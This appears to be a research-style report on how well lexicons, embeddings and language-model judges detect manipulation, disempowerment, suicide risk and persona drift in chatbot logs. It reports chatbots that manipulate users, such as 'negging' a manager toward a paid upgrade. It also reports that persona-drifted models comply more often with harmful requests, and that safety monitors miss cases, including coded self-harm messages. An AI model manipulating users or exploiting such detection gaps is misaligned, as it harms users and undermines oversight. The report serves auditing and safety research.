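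The low flag rate means that the system's specificity is much higher than the invented detector's. Even if every severe rating for reality distortion were false, the false positive rate would be only about 0.076 per cent, so specificity must be at least 99.92 per cent. Precision could still be high or low, because specificity would be 99.96 per cent if half of the severe ratings were false and 99.93 per cent if nine in ten were.

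Fifty conversations are too few to distinguish between those possibilities. As a rule of thumb, if a test makes no errors in n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). A detector that raised no false flags in fifty harmless conversations could therefore still have a false positive rate of 6 per cent. To show that specificity is at least 99.93 per cent, someone would have to read roughly 4,400 harmless conversations and find no false flags among them.

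Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations would take far less work, and a hundred of the 1,140 would be enough to estimate precision to within about ten percentage points. The researchers viewed no user data without permission, which presumably ruled this out. They warn that their method gives a broad picture, not a precise measurement of rates.

They also describe a group of conversations misclassified by the scale for treating the chatbot as an authority. The scale was supposed to find users who called the chatbot "Master" or deferred to it in similar ways, but it also flagged conversations in which users made the chatbot call *them* "Master". Opus made the same wrong-speaker error as word lists, even though it had read the whole conversation.

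The first screen lost some cases too. In a test on 5,000 conversations with user ratings, Haiku discarded 11.7 per cent of those in which Opus found moderate or severe disempowerment potential. That estimate treats Opus as correct, so it leaves out any case that both models missed. In the main study, Haiku discarded 93 per cent of conversations, compared with 78 per cent in the test, and nobody measured how many cases it lost there.

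### How benchmarks hide the problem

Most tests of manipulation detectors use a collection in which manipulation is common. This makes sense for comparing detectors, because a test with one positive case in a thousand would need a very large number of labels. But the published precision depends on how common manipulation is in the collection as well as on the detector, and readers often attribute it to the detector alone.

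A test of OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how misleading this can be. In *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked the model whether film dialogues contained manipulation, without giving it any examples. They used dialogues from the MentalManip dataset on which all three human annotators had agreed. The model's precision was 0.741, its recall 0.952 and its accuracy 0.739.

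They did not report the false positive rate, but these three numbers are enough to derive it. Let p be the share of dialogues that are manipulative.

1. The model correctly flags 0.952p of all dialogues and misses 0.048p.
2. A precision of 0.741 means 0.259 false flags for every 0.741 correct ones, so false flags make up 0.952p × 0.259/0.741 = 0.333p.
3. Accuracy is 1 minus both kinds of error, so 0.739 = 1 − 0.048p − 0.333p, which gives p = 0.69.
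4. False flags therefore make up 0.333 × 0.69 = 0.23 of all dialogues. Harmless dialogues make up only 0.31, so the model flagged about 73 per cent of them.

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset, supports this calculation. It reports 2.24 manipulative dialogues for every non-manipulative one, so 69 per cent are manipulative. A program that flagged every dialogue would have had a precision of 0.69, a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0.69. GPT-4o did only slightly better.

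At a base rate of 1 per cent, a detector with these error rates would have a precision of about 1.3 per cent. This figure is calculated from an old model's results on film scripts, not measured on chat logs. Yang and colleagues examined some of the model's explanations and found that it gave too much weight to verbal cues and informal speech and tended to label conflict as manipulation. Word lists make similar mistakes.

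Wang and colleagues saw the effect of a lower base rate when they had GPT-4 Turbo search a whole collection of film dialogues for candidates for their dataset. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged 464 (34 per cent) to be manipulative. Film characters often scheme, so the percentage would probably be lower for most chat logs.

Newer models do better, but still not well enough when manipulation is rare. In *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026), language models wrote responses with and without covert influence of ten kinds, including emotional manipulation and hidden advertising. Half of the test responses contained one of these kinds. Other models then judged whether each response was manipulative, without being told which kinds to look for. The table shows precision at two base rates, calculated from the published error rates, with GPT-4o's results on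 the film dialogues for comparison.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 50% base rate | Precision at 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (film dialogues) | 95% | 73% | 57% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 60% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 81% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 88% | 7% |
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 94% | 14% |

The model with the best precision, o3, missed more than half of the manipulative responses. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false flags than GPT-4.1 but also missed more cases. Telling GPT-5.4 exactly which kind of influence to look for raised its recall to 82 per cent but barely changed its precision at a 1 per cent base rate.

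The test was easy in some ways, since the influence was overt and each response stood alone. It may also exaggerate false positives, because a response could contain a second kind of influence that the labels didn't cover. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, rely on auditors being able to detect it, which they can't yet do. None of the models in the table is current, so this conclusion needs retesting. But at this base rate, a new model would need a false positive rate below 1 per cent for most of its flags to be correct.

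Low prevalence also reduces precision outside psychology. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, calculates that GPT-5.1 would have a precision of 4.0 per cent if 2 per cent of citations were faulty.

### Long conversations collect false flags

An any-hit rule makes long conversations prone to false flags even when the detector classifies whole messages instead of single words. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 100 messages has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one false flag. Specificity is therefore 99 per cent for messages but 37 per cent for conversations of that length.

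| Harmless messages in the conversation | Chance of at least one false flag | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – |
| 14 | 13% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 63% | 8% |
| 500 | 99% | 88% |

The second row is the median conversation length in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of 82 per conversation. The average is far above the median because a minority of conversations were extremely long.

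If one hit is enough to flag a conversation, a detector with independent errors can wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,000 to keep false flags to 1 per cent of 100-message conversations. Requiring three hits helps with conversations of moderate length but not with the longest. It also works only if errors are independent, and a user who is writing a vampire novel with the chatbot may trigger three false hits as easily as one.

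The length effect is a particular problem when measuring dependence. Heavy users have more and longer conversations, so they will collect more flags even from a detector that flags messages at random. A researcher might find that flagged users spend more time with the chatbot and take this as evidence that the dependence lexicon works, although the any-hit rule alone would produce the same result.

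Moore and colleagues used a design that largely avoids this problem. They measured how many messages followed each message, taking into account its position in the conversation. After a message that expressed romantic interest, from either side, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average. Random false hits would not create that pattern, because they would be equally common before short and long continuations.

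### When low precision is acceptable

A precision of 6 per cent can be acceptable when flags are easy to check. Airport metal detectors mostly stop people with belts and keys, and nobody minds much because a second check takes a few seconds. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that, in medicine, one must consider what happens after a flag before calling a precision too low.

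They cite an economic analysis of suicide prediction in American primary care. It found that, with a specificity of 95 per cent, a safety plan and follow-up phone calls would be cost-effective even if only 0.8 per cent of flagged patients went on to attempt suicide. The figure was 1.7 per cent for cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more. They say low precision is less of a problem if a flag does the patient no harm and the help has other benefits, but acknowledge that frequent false alarms can make clinicians start ignoring them.

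The best example from chat logs is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which tested a language model that flagged signs of suicide risk or self-harm in conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker. Clinicians who did not know which conversations the model had flagged read 600 chosen at random and found such signs in six. The model had flagged all six and five others. At this base rate of 1 per cent, its precision was 55 per cent even though its specificity was 99.2 per cent.

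Because the sample was random, this test estimates precision in real use, which the 50 oversampled Claude conversations could not do. But the small numbers leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 54 to 100 per cent for recall and about 23 to 83 per cent for precision.

In the same study, a stricter threshold reduced the work of reviewing flags. The model classified each conversation four times. In September 2025, one positive result was enough for a flag, and clinicians confirmed 45 of the 276 flagged conversations they reviewed (16 per cent). In December, a flag required three positive results, and clinicians confirmed 35 of 68 (51 per cent). These figures exclude conversations that the app's own safety classifier had already caught, which were probably the more obvious ones.

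A strict threshold can produce high precision even for very rare messages. In the logs of the 19 harmed users, Moore and colleagues had a language model score each message from 0 to 10 for suicidal thoughts and flagged only those scoring 9 or more. Two researchers read all 81 flagged messages and confirmed 69 (85 per cent). Even if users had sent only a third of the messages in the logs, the 12 false flags would amount to about one per 11,000 user messages. For violent thoughts, the researchers confirmed 82 of 133 flagged messages (62 per cent). But they read only a few of the messages below the threshold, so nobody knows how many cases it missed.

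Missed cases are the main danger of any first screen, because reviewers never see them. One user of the app Ash had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the app's safety classifier did not trigger when the user later wrote only in that code. A lexicon would have missed those messages too, and few word lists come with a recall estimate, which would show how many cases they miss.

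Reviewers also need enough time. At a precision of 6.4 per cent, they would read about 16 flagged conversations to find one true case. If each took ten minutes, an auditor with 100,000 logs would need about 178 hours to review the 1,067 flags, which is manageable for a small team. A company with 100 million conversations a day would need about 22,000 full-time reviewers.

A second automated stage can reduce the load. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built a low-compute, embedding-based screen for chatbot behaviours such as claiming to have emotions or discouraging human relationships. They set its threshold to catch at least 90 per cent of cases in their development data, then had a language model judge whatever the screen flagged. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the screen cut calls to the language model by 97.1 per cent. The combined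 system had an average precision of 0.86 on a set of human-labelled responses, but the researchers had enriched that set with positive cases, so the figure does not apply to WildChat.

How much a second stage improves precision depends on whether both stages wrongly flag the same conversations. If a first screen kept 7.4 per cent of conversations and 88 per cent of the true cases, roughly the figures for Haiku, the base rate of severe reality distortion potential among the conversations it kept would rise from 0.076 to 0.91 per cent. A second detector with 90 per cent recall and 99 per cent specificity would then have a precision of 45 per cent. But if every conversation the second detector wrongly flags also passes the screen, all 999 false flags remain and precision stays below 6 per cent. A word list followed by a model that flags emotional language too readily could come close to that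 worst case.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirm 90 per cent of the 68 true cases and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the 999 false flags, they will have 61 correct findings and 50 incorrect ones. Clinicians reviewing the Ash conversations agreed 97 per cent of the time, so such errors may be uncommon for suicide risk. They are a bigger worry for manipulation, because MentalManip's annotators reached a kappa of only about 0.60.

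False flags can also do harm. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a flag may lead a stranger to read them. That intrusion is easier to justify for a possible suicide than for a possibly clingy goodbye. If a flag automatically leads to a warning, a suspended account or a public accusation against a company, a precision of 6 per cent is indefensible.

Counting flags without reviewing them is also misleading, even when no one faces consequences for being flagged. The detector in the first example flags 1.07 per cent of conversations, about 14 times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that when content is rare, false positives distort prevalence estimates more than missed cases do. If a company halved the true rate by making its chatbot safer, the flag rate would fall only from 1.07 to 1.03 per cent,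 and an auditor tracking flags would hardly notice.

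## Can word counts track persona drift in long conversations?

Persona drift is a change, so a flag on a single message cannot show it. A detector must compare messages with a reference point, but the subject, the length of the replies and the user's style also change over a long conversation.

### Drift from what?

The start of the same conversation is the most convenient reference point for measuring drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared later behaviour with an early sample in simulated conversations lasting 28 turns. The researchers acknowledge that this measures stability, not fidelity to the intended persona. If the chatbot starts out of character, its later behaviour is compared with the wrong persona.

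Comparing replies with the intended persona requires a clear description of it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that the usual "assistant" is an underspecified fictional character, whose gaps a model fills with patterns from its training data. If so, a chatbot can behave surprisingly without departing from any well-defined character. A company could instead use its chatbot's average manner across many conversations as the baseline, but that average depends on what people talk about.

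The user's style can also change the word counts. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 open models continue dialogues from film scripts, radio interviews and material written by English learners. They used LIWC to compare how often each model and the previous speaker used nine kinds of function word. The similarity score for each kind is 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are the two speakers' rates. If prepositions make up 10 per cent of one speaker's words and 15 per cent of the other's, the score is 1 − 5/25 = 0.8.

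Averaged over the nine kinds of words, the models' lines matched the previous speaker significantly better than randomly chosen lines did in 44 of 48 tests. Models trained to follow instructions generally matched the previous speaker less closely than those trained only to predict text. The tests didn't use chatbot logs, but the same effect in those logs could look like persona drift. If a user starts with careful paragraphs and ends with fragments, the chatbot's word counts may change too.

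A chatbot's tone sometimes changes because the user asked for a new one. In *ConvoDrift*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) generated 15,727 conversations in which a user requests successive rewrites of a text such as an email or a tweet. They label each request for a new tone or style as "drift". A word count could detect the resulting change but could not distinguish it from an unrequested one.

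### Putting the same question to a copy

A lexicon has its best chance in an experiment that holds most of these things still. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, built one from 57 sessions that 29 people donated. Most are programming sessions with Claude Code or a similar assistant, Codex CLI. They range from 28 to 2,484 user turns. The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the session up to a chosen point.
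2. Tell the model to set the coding aside, and put one question to the copy.
3. Keep the answer and discard the copy, so that the question cannot affect the rest of the session.
4. Put the same question to the same model after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.

The chatbot answers 25 questions about its identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user and coding, such as "Are we friends?" and "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without knowing whether it followed the filler or the real session. The drift gap is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the real session.

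The main comparison covered 23 models and used the five coding questions. The researchers took the preceding text from one session of 9,643 messages, which they cut at 12 points. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Among the models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
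| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Opus 4.1 stated preferences freely after both the session and the filler, so a detector with a fixed threshold might flag it constantly even though its manner had not changed. GPT-4o drifted but still scored higher after the session than Haiku 4.5 did after the filler.

Fixed questions remove much of the subject confound because both answers are about the same thing. If a model answers that it has no favourite language after the filler but picks Python after the session, the difference can't come from a new question, or from prompt length alone, since the filler was as long as the session. On factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?", 21 of 22 models showed no gap.

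Ordinary logs rarely contain such a comparison, because few users ask a chatbot about its favourite language at message 100 and again at message 8,800. If they did, the chatbot could repeat its earlier answer, which would still be in the conversation. An auditor could replay an old log to a copy of the chatbot and question it, but would need the same version of the model and any hidden instructions the original had received.

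### Six features of a reply

Ding and colleagues also described each answer with a "fingerprint" of six features that a simple program can calculate:

- hedges such as "as an AI" and "I don't have", per 100 characters
- expressive phrases such as "I prefer" and "my favorite", per 100 characters
- commitment, which is 1 if the answer names something on a fixed list (Python, Beethoven, chess and so on), has an expressive phrase and has no hedge, and otherwise 0
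- the number of em dashes
- the number of paragraph breaks
- the logarithm of the answer's length

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of features that varies most. In 600 answers, the first component accounted for 35 per cent of the variance. Six unrelated features on a common scale would each account for about 17 per cent. Answers with high values on this component were more likely to get low scores from the judge. The calculation did not use the judge's scores, so the match is good evidence that the judge was responding to a real difference in the text.

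It is weaker evidence for the word lists, because dashes, paragraph breaks and length contribute to the component too. The researchers show the match in a plot, from which an auditor cannot work out how often the lists would misclassify an answer. Three published answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 about its favourite language illustrate the difficulty. The counts below come from applying the two lists to the published openings, so the full answers might contain more matches.

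| Judge's score | Preceding text | From the opening | Hedges | Expressive phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Filler | "I don't have personal preferences or favorites in the way humans do" | 1 | 1 ("I find") |
| 1 | Real session | "I'd say Python" | 0 | 1 ("I'd say") |
| 0 | Real session | "Python — for the same reason it dominates ML research" | 0 | 0 |

The hedge list separates the first answer from the other two. The expressive list misses the most drifted answer, which states a preference without a phrase like "I prefer". The commitment feature requires an expressive phrase, so it is also 0 here, even though the model has plainly committed to Python.

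The word lists would be less accurate on ordinary coding messages. "I can't find that file" would count as a hedge, and "I recommend pinning the version" would count as an expressive phrase. "Go ahead, I think it works" would count as a commitment, because the list includes the programming language Go. The fixed questions reduce these false matches by limiting the topics of the answers.

### How reliable is the judge?

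Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 rate 190 of the answers that Sonnet 4.6 had rated. The two judges gave the same score in 61.1 per cent of cases and were within one point in 93.7 per cent, with a kappa of 0.42 and a rank correlation of 0.75. These figures measure agreement between two language models, not between the lexicon and a judge. They also don't show that people would agree with either model, a limitation that *Prompting Against Persona Drift* acknowledges for its own panel of four model judges.

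Averages were more stable than single ratings, and both judges found an average gap of 0.32 in this sample. But five answers per condition were too few to measure the gap for a single model. In the first check, which used five, Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.80 with Sonnet as judge and −0.20 with GPT-5. With 125 answers per condition, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.82.

The choice of judge mattered more when the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions. The average gap was about 0.17 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. Their combined estimate was 0.04, about 1 per cent of the scale. All five judges, however, scored Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Newer models can also differ widely. In September 2026, with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

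The scale defines good character narrowly, since it treats disclaiming preferences as the mark of an assistant. A company might be happy for its coding assistant to have a favourite language. Ding and colleagues say they measure the observable manner of the replies, not an underlying persona, which is the more defensible reading.

An auditor who used reply length as a proxy for persona would rank Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5 in the wrong order. The researchers also asked models for a single command with no introduction. Opus 4.1, which had no persona gap, typically gave an answer 7.9 times as long after the main session as after the filler. The ratio was only 2.3 for Haiku 4.5, which had one of the largest persona gaps.

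### A shift that starts early

Much of the change in these sessions happened near the start, although "drift" suggests a gradual movement. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one message. Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five messages and a gap of 0.68 after 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present by the first tenth of the session and then declined slightly. It also persisted after compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long session with a summary. The average change across 169 compactions was −0.03.

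A detector that looks for a steady trend could therefore miss the shift. If an auditor compared Sonnet 4.5's first 50 messages with its last 50, the model might already have shifted in the first group. The filler avoids this problem by providing a reference point outside the conversation.

But the filler does not control for the subject of the text before the question. Real programming text differs from nonsense in many ways, and one of Sonnet 4.5's answers refers to "the extensive context of what we're working on". The researchers found about the same shift with shuffled or unrelated real sessions, so they attribute it to real working material in general rather than to the history of one session.

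Claude wrote the chatbot replies in the session, so most of the 23 models were also given another chatbot's replies. A GPT or Gemini model that seemed to drift might have been imitating Claude. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how each model drifts in a conversation containing its own replies.

### Distance between two answers

An alternative is to compare whole answers instead of counting phrases. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, simulated conversations in which one language model played a client with an assigned persona. They put fixed questions to the client before the conversation and again at set points, using separate calls so that the questions stayed out of the dialogue. They then turned each answer into an embedding and calculated

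drift = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the products and divides the total by both embeddings' lengths. Drift is 0 if the embeddings point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers: one for manner (positive for cheerful, negative for curt), one for cooking and one for tax. Real embeddings are far longer, and their individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings. A cheerful early answer about cooking is (1, 2, 0), and a curt later one is (−1, 2, 0). Both have length √5, so their similarity is (−1 + 4 + 0)/(√5 × √5) = 0.6, and the drift is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

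| Later answer | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, about cooking | (1, 2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Curt, about cooking | (−1, 2, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cheerful, about tax | (1, 0, 2) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Curt, about tax | (−1, 0, 2) | −0.2 | 1.2 |

In this example, changing the subject but not the manner produces twice as much "drift" as a real change of manner. Comparing the first and last replies in an ordinary log would have the same problem.

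Luo and Laban use fixed questions to avoid this problem, and assume that the answers do not depend on the topic. That assumption is doubtful for one of their three questions, which asks what values guide the client's decisions "in this situation". A client who begins by discussing a divorce and ends by discussing a new job could give two different answers without any change of character. The topic is less likely to affect answers to their question about what motivates the client at this stage of life.

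The study used the drift score to test a new way of presenting the conversation to each model, which labels every message as the model's own or its partner's. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced drift by 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the question. The score is useful for such comparisons, but it has no obvious threshold at which a difference becomes a change of persona. The study's human annotators looked for a related failure, in which one speaker takes over the other's role, and their labels do not establish a threshold for the drift score.

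Embeddings can also miss a change that a word count would detect. Kotalawala and colleagues found that requests for a new tone changed a text's wording while its semantic similarity to the earlier version stayed high. If a chatbot becomes colder but gives the same advice, the embeddings of its replies may therefore barely change.

### Measuring inside the model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for persona in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as bard, ghost and consultant, using five instructions for each role. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. This gave a direction in activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis. Projecting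 a reply's activations onto it gives one number, which falls as the model moves away from its default persona.

Three other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each pairing of a tested model with a simulated user had 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their default persona when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness.

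This pattern could reflect the subject of the conversation as much as the persona. Lu and colleagues embedded 15,000 user messages for each tested model and used the embeddings to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message alone explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only about 10 per cent of the change from the model's previous reply. So a model's position depended largely on what the user had just written, and a practical question could bring it back towards the default. The shifts therefore look more like responses to individual messages than a gradual loss of persona.

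However, a message's embedding captures more than its subject. Asking for a checklist kept the models near their default, while accusing them of "still hedging" moved them away from it. The accusation puts pressure on the model's persona, so part of the prediction may reflect that pressure rather than the topic.

Lu and colleagues did several things that help to separate persona from subject:

- They built the axis from answers to the same 240 questions in every role, so the questions' subjects could not create it.
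- They changed the activations directly. Pushing a model away from the default end made it more willing to take on another identity, with no change to the prompt.
- They gave a model a role and an unrelated first question, followed by a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the default, the more often the model complied with the request (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).
- They replayed troubling conversations with the same user messages while preventing the projection from falling below a set level. The replies became less harmful although the subject was the same.

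These tests are good evidence that the axis affects character, but they do not show how much of the difference between therapy and coding comes from character. A gentle reply to a grieving person may lie further from "consultant" than a bug fix does, even if the chatbot is behaving as its makers intended. Position on the axis is also an imperfect guide to harm. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the default, but the demon complied with more harmful requests. A researcher could separate subject from persona more directly by asking the same question after each type of conversation and comparing the projections of the answers.

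Lu and colleagues measured replies about code in short simulated conversations, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted much longer sessions with personal questions. Their results for coding seem to conflict, but both could be correct, because a model might stay in character while fixing a bug and still answer an unexpected question about itself in a new way.

The two measures also disagreed in one model, Qwen 3 32B. When Ding and colleagues pushed its activations back towards the default end of the axis, the judge's score fell by 0.24 instead of recovering. They tested only one layer and four strengths, including zero, and did not check whether the text stayed fluent. Still, a projection and a rating of the text are not interchangeable measures of persona. Outside auditors can usually only rate the text, because a transcript does not contain activations.

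### Flat replies and wandering ones

*PersonaDrift* (Lai and Mihailidis, 2025), a benchmark from dementia care, compares simple and richer methods of detecting drift. It simulates 60 days of replies from eight people with dementia to a digital reminder system, with some replies gradually becoming flatter and shorter and others increasingly off-topic. The drift is in the user, not a chatbot, and the replies are synthetic, although interviews with patients and caregivers informed them.

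To detect flattened sentiment, the researchers used reply length and scores from two ready-made sentiment tools, VADER and TextBlob. The best method was CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far scores fall below the person's average for the first ten replies. If x is the new score, μ is that average and k is an allowance for normal variation, the new total is the smaller of 0 and (old total + x − μ + k). With μ = 0.5 and k = 0.1, three replies that score 0.3 take the total from 0 to −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. With a threshold of −0.25, the third reply triggers a flag, although no single reply would do so alone.

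They reported F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table gives the range across the eight users and three speeds of change.

| Inserted change | Method | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened sentiment | CUSUM on sentiment and length | 0.87–1.00 |
| Off-topic replies | CUSUM on distance from the expected reply | 0.05–0.51 |
| Off-topic replies | Model that predicts the next reply's embedding | 0.33–0.76 |
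| Off-topic replies | Embedding classifier trained on other users | 0.39–1.00 |
| Off-topic replies | Embedding classifier trained on the same user | 0.94–1.00 |

The comparison makes both winning approaches look better than they are. A language model had made the flat replies shorter and less emotional, and the length count and sentiment tools measured those two qualities. The classifiers learned from replies already labelled as normal or off-topic, which an auditor of real logs would rarely have for each user. CUSUM did not learn from labelled off-topic replies, and it did badly even though its input was distance in meaning rather than a word count.

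Personal baselines helped most with people with unusual styles. For the most expressive user, the classifier trained on other people reached an F1 of 0.39 to 0.56, while the one trained on that user's own replies reached 1.00. Tracking a chatbot's persona could require a similar baseline for each model, as the contrast between Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o suggests.

The reminder system also asked about medication, hygiene and other routines week after week, so its prompts worked rather like the fixed questions in the coding study. Most chat logs lack this consistency. Ten early replies can be a fair baseline for someone who keeps answering similar prompts, but not for someone whose chat moves from one subject to another.

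## Do embedding-based and model-based detectors do better?

A detector that considers context should avoid many of the errors that come from counting words. A language model can recognise "I'm not addicted to this" as a denial, and is unlikely to mistake "kill the process" for a threat. Models probably detect manipulation better than word lists, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have published several collections of labelled dialogues for testing manipulation detectors, but none of the four studies described below scored a lexicon on the same dialogues. The case for models rests mainly on how often they agree with human readers.

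### Manipulation in films, game shows and simulated chats

MentalManip (2024), the oldest of the four collections, consists of 4,000 dialogues from film scripts, selected partly with a phrase list. Wang and colleagues gathered 175 phrases that often occur in manipulative conversations and simplified them to match more text. For example, "It's fine, nobody cares about me anyway" became "nobody cares about me". Phrases of up to four words had to match completely, but those of more than ten words needed only a 70 per cent match. Phrase matching produced 1,406 candidate dialogues, and a small trained language model added another 3,739.

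The phrase list served only as a way to find candidate dialogues, not as a detector. Testing it on the finished dataset would give distorted results. Its precision would look worse than it is because the harmless dialogues include some that the phrases picked out by mistake, and its recall would look better than it is because the dataset lacks any manipulation that neither search found.

Counting emotional words would probably not separate manipulative dialogues from harmless ones, because joy and anger were the two most common emotions in both groups. The groups were also thoroughly mixed when Wang and colleagues plotted the dialogues' embeddings in two dimensions. Such a plot discards most of the information in an embedding, however, so a trained classifier may still find a boundary. RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained on the labelled dialogues, partly separated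 the groups. It caught 90 per cent of the manipulative test dialogues, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 55 per cent of the harmless ones.

Early prompted models often mistook rudeness for manipulation. Given 899 harmless dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 as manipulative and Llama-2-7B flagged 895. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT models tended to flag dialogues with profanity even when nobody was trying to manipulate anyone. Training models on existing collections of hate speech, offensive language and posts about stress did not help much.

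*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the problem of chatbot transcripts, although its conversations are simulated. Three language models wrote both sides of conversations in which a chatbot steers a user towards a choice, such as buying an upgrade. The chatbot was told to use one of seven manipulative tactics, to be persuasive or simply to be helpful. Seven people then rated 553 conversations. They saw manipulation in 84 per cent of those where the chatbot was told to use a tactic, 75 per cent where it was told to be persuasive and 10 per cent where it was told to be helpful.

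One tactic was "negging", which means making someone feel bad about themselves so that they will comply. In a published example, the chatbot tells a manager that meetings without the premium features can feel "almost like you're not quite hitting your stride as a leader". A manipulation lexicon would flag nothing in that sentence. A language model might detect the insult and the sales pitch that follows, but it also flags insults where people see none. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 71 per cent of the negging, but more than half of its negging flags were wrong.

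Contro and colleagues compared such large prompted models with a small detector that people could run on their own devices. The detector uses the language model BERT to turn each sentence into an embedding, then passes the sequence of embeddings to a network trained on the human labels. Its average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) across all labels was 0.61, against 0.62 for Gemini, which the researchers call comparable.

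That average hides an important difference in how well the detectors judged whether a conversation was manipulative at all. Gemini's F1 was 0.91 and the small detector's was 0.81. The published counts suggest that people considered between two thirds and three quarters of the conversations manipulative. Flagging every conversation would therefore give an F1 of 0.80 to 0.86, so the small detector did no better than that on this measure.

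### One model in three settings

Small models can do better with more elaborate training. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation*, used distillation, in which a large model's output helps to train a smaller one. Their method has three stages:

1. The large model, Llama 3 70B, writes extra training dialogues by recombining pairs that have the same label.
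2. It explains the correct label for each dialogue, then writes a deliberately wrong explanation and a critique of it.
3. The small model learns from all this material, then trains without the critiques, and finally practises only the yes-or-no decision.

It is hard to explain why a dialogue is harmless because there is little to cite, whereas an explanation of why one is manipulative can cite threats or flattery. The critiques address this difficulty by explaining what is wrong with a false accusation, which gives the small model more to learn from.

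Gao and colleagues tested the results on MentalManip, on courtroom exchanges from another dataset, and on ReaMent, their own collection of 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos. The table gives recall and the false positive rate. The false positive rates for GPT-5 Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Detector | Films: recall / false positives | Web videos: recall / false positives | Courtroom: recall / false positives |
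|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat, prompted | 96% / 80% | 95% / 85% | 46% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 92% / 64% | 71% / 57% | 40% / 1% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, distilled | 86% / 44% | 83% / 23% | 80% / 4% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, distilled | 90% / 47% | 90% / 43% | 99% / 21% |

Language models avoid the crudest confounds from domain vocabulary, but their errors still depend on the kind of conversation. GPT-5 Chat flagged most of the harmless dialogues from films and videos but hardly any of the harmless ones from the courtroom. It also missed more than half of the manipulation in the courtroom dialogues. The model may classify hard questioning as normal for a lawyer. Different people labelled the courtroom dialogues, so different labelling standards could also explain the result. Either way, an auditor who measured the error rate in one setting and assumed it in another could be wrong by a factor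 of 17.

The distilled models did better than much larger ones despite having only about four billion parameters each, but they had trained on examples from each collection, so they could learn the annotators' standards as well as the signs of manipulation. This advantage may not carry over to chat logs. Even with Phi's results on web videos, precision would be only about 3.5 per cent if 1 per cent of dialogues were manipulative.

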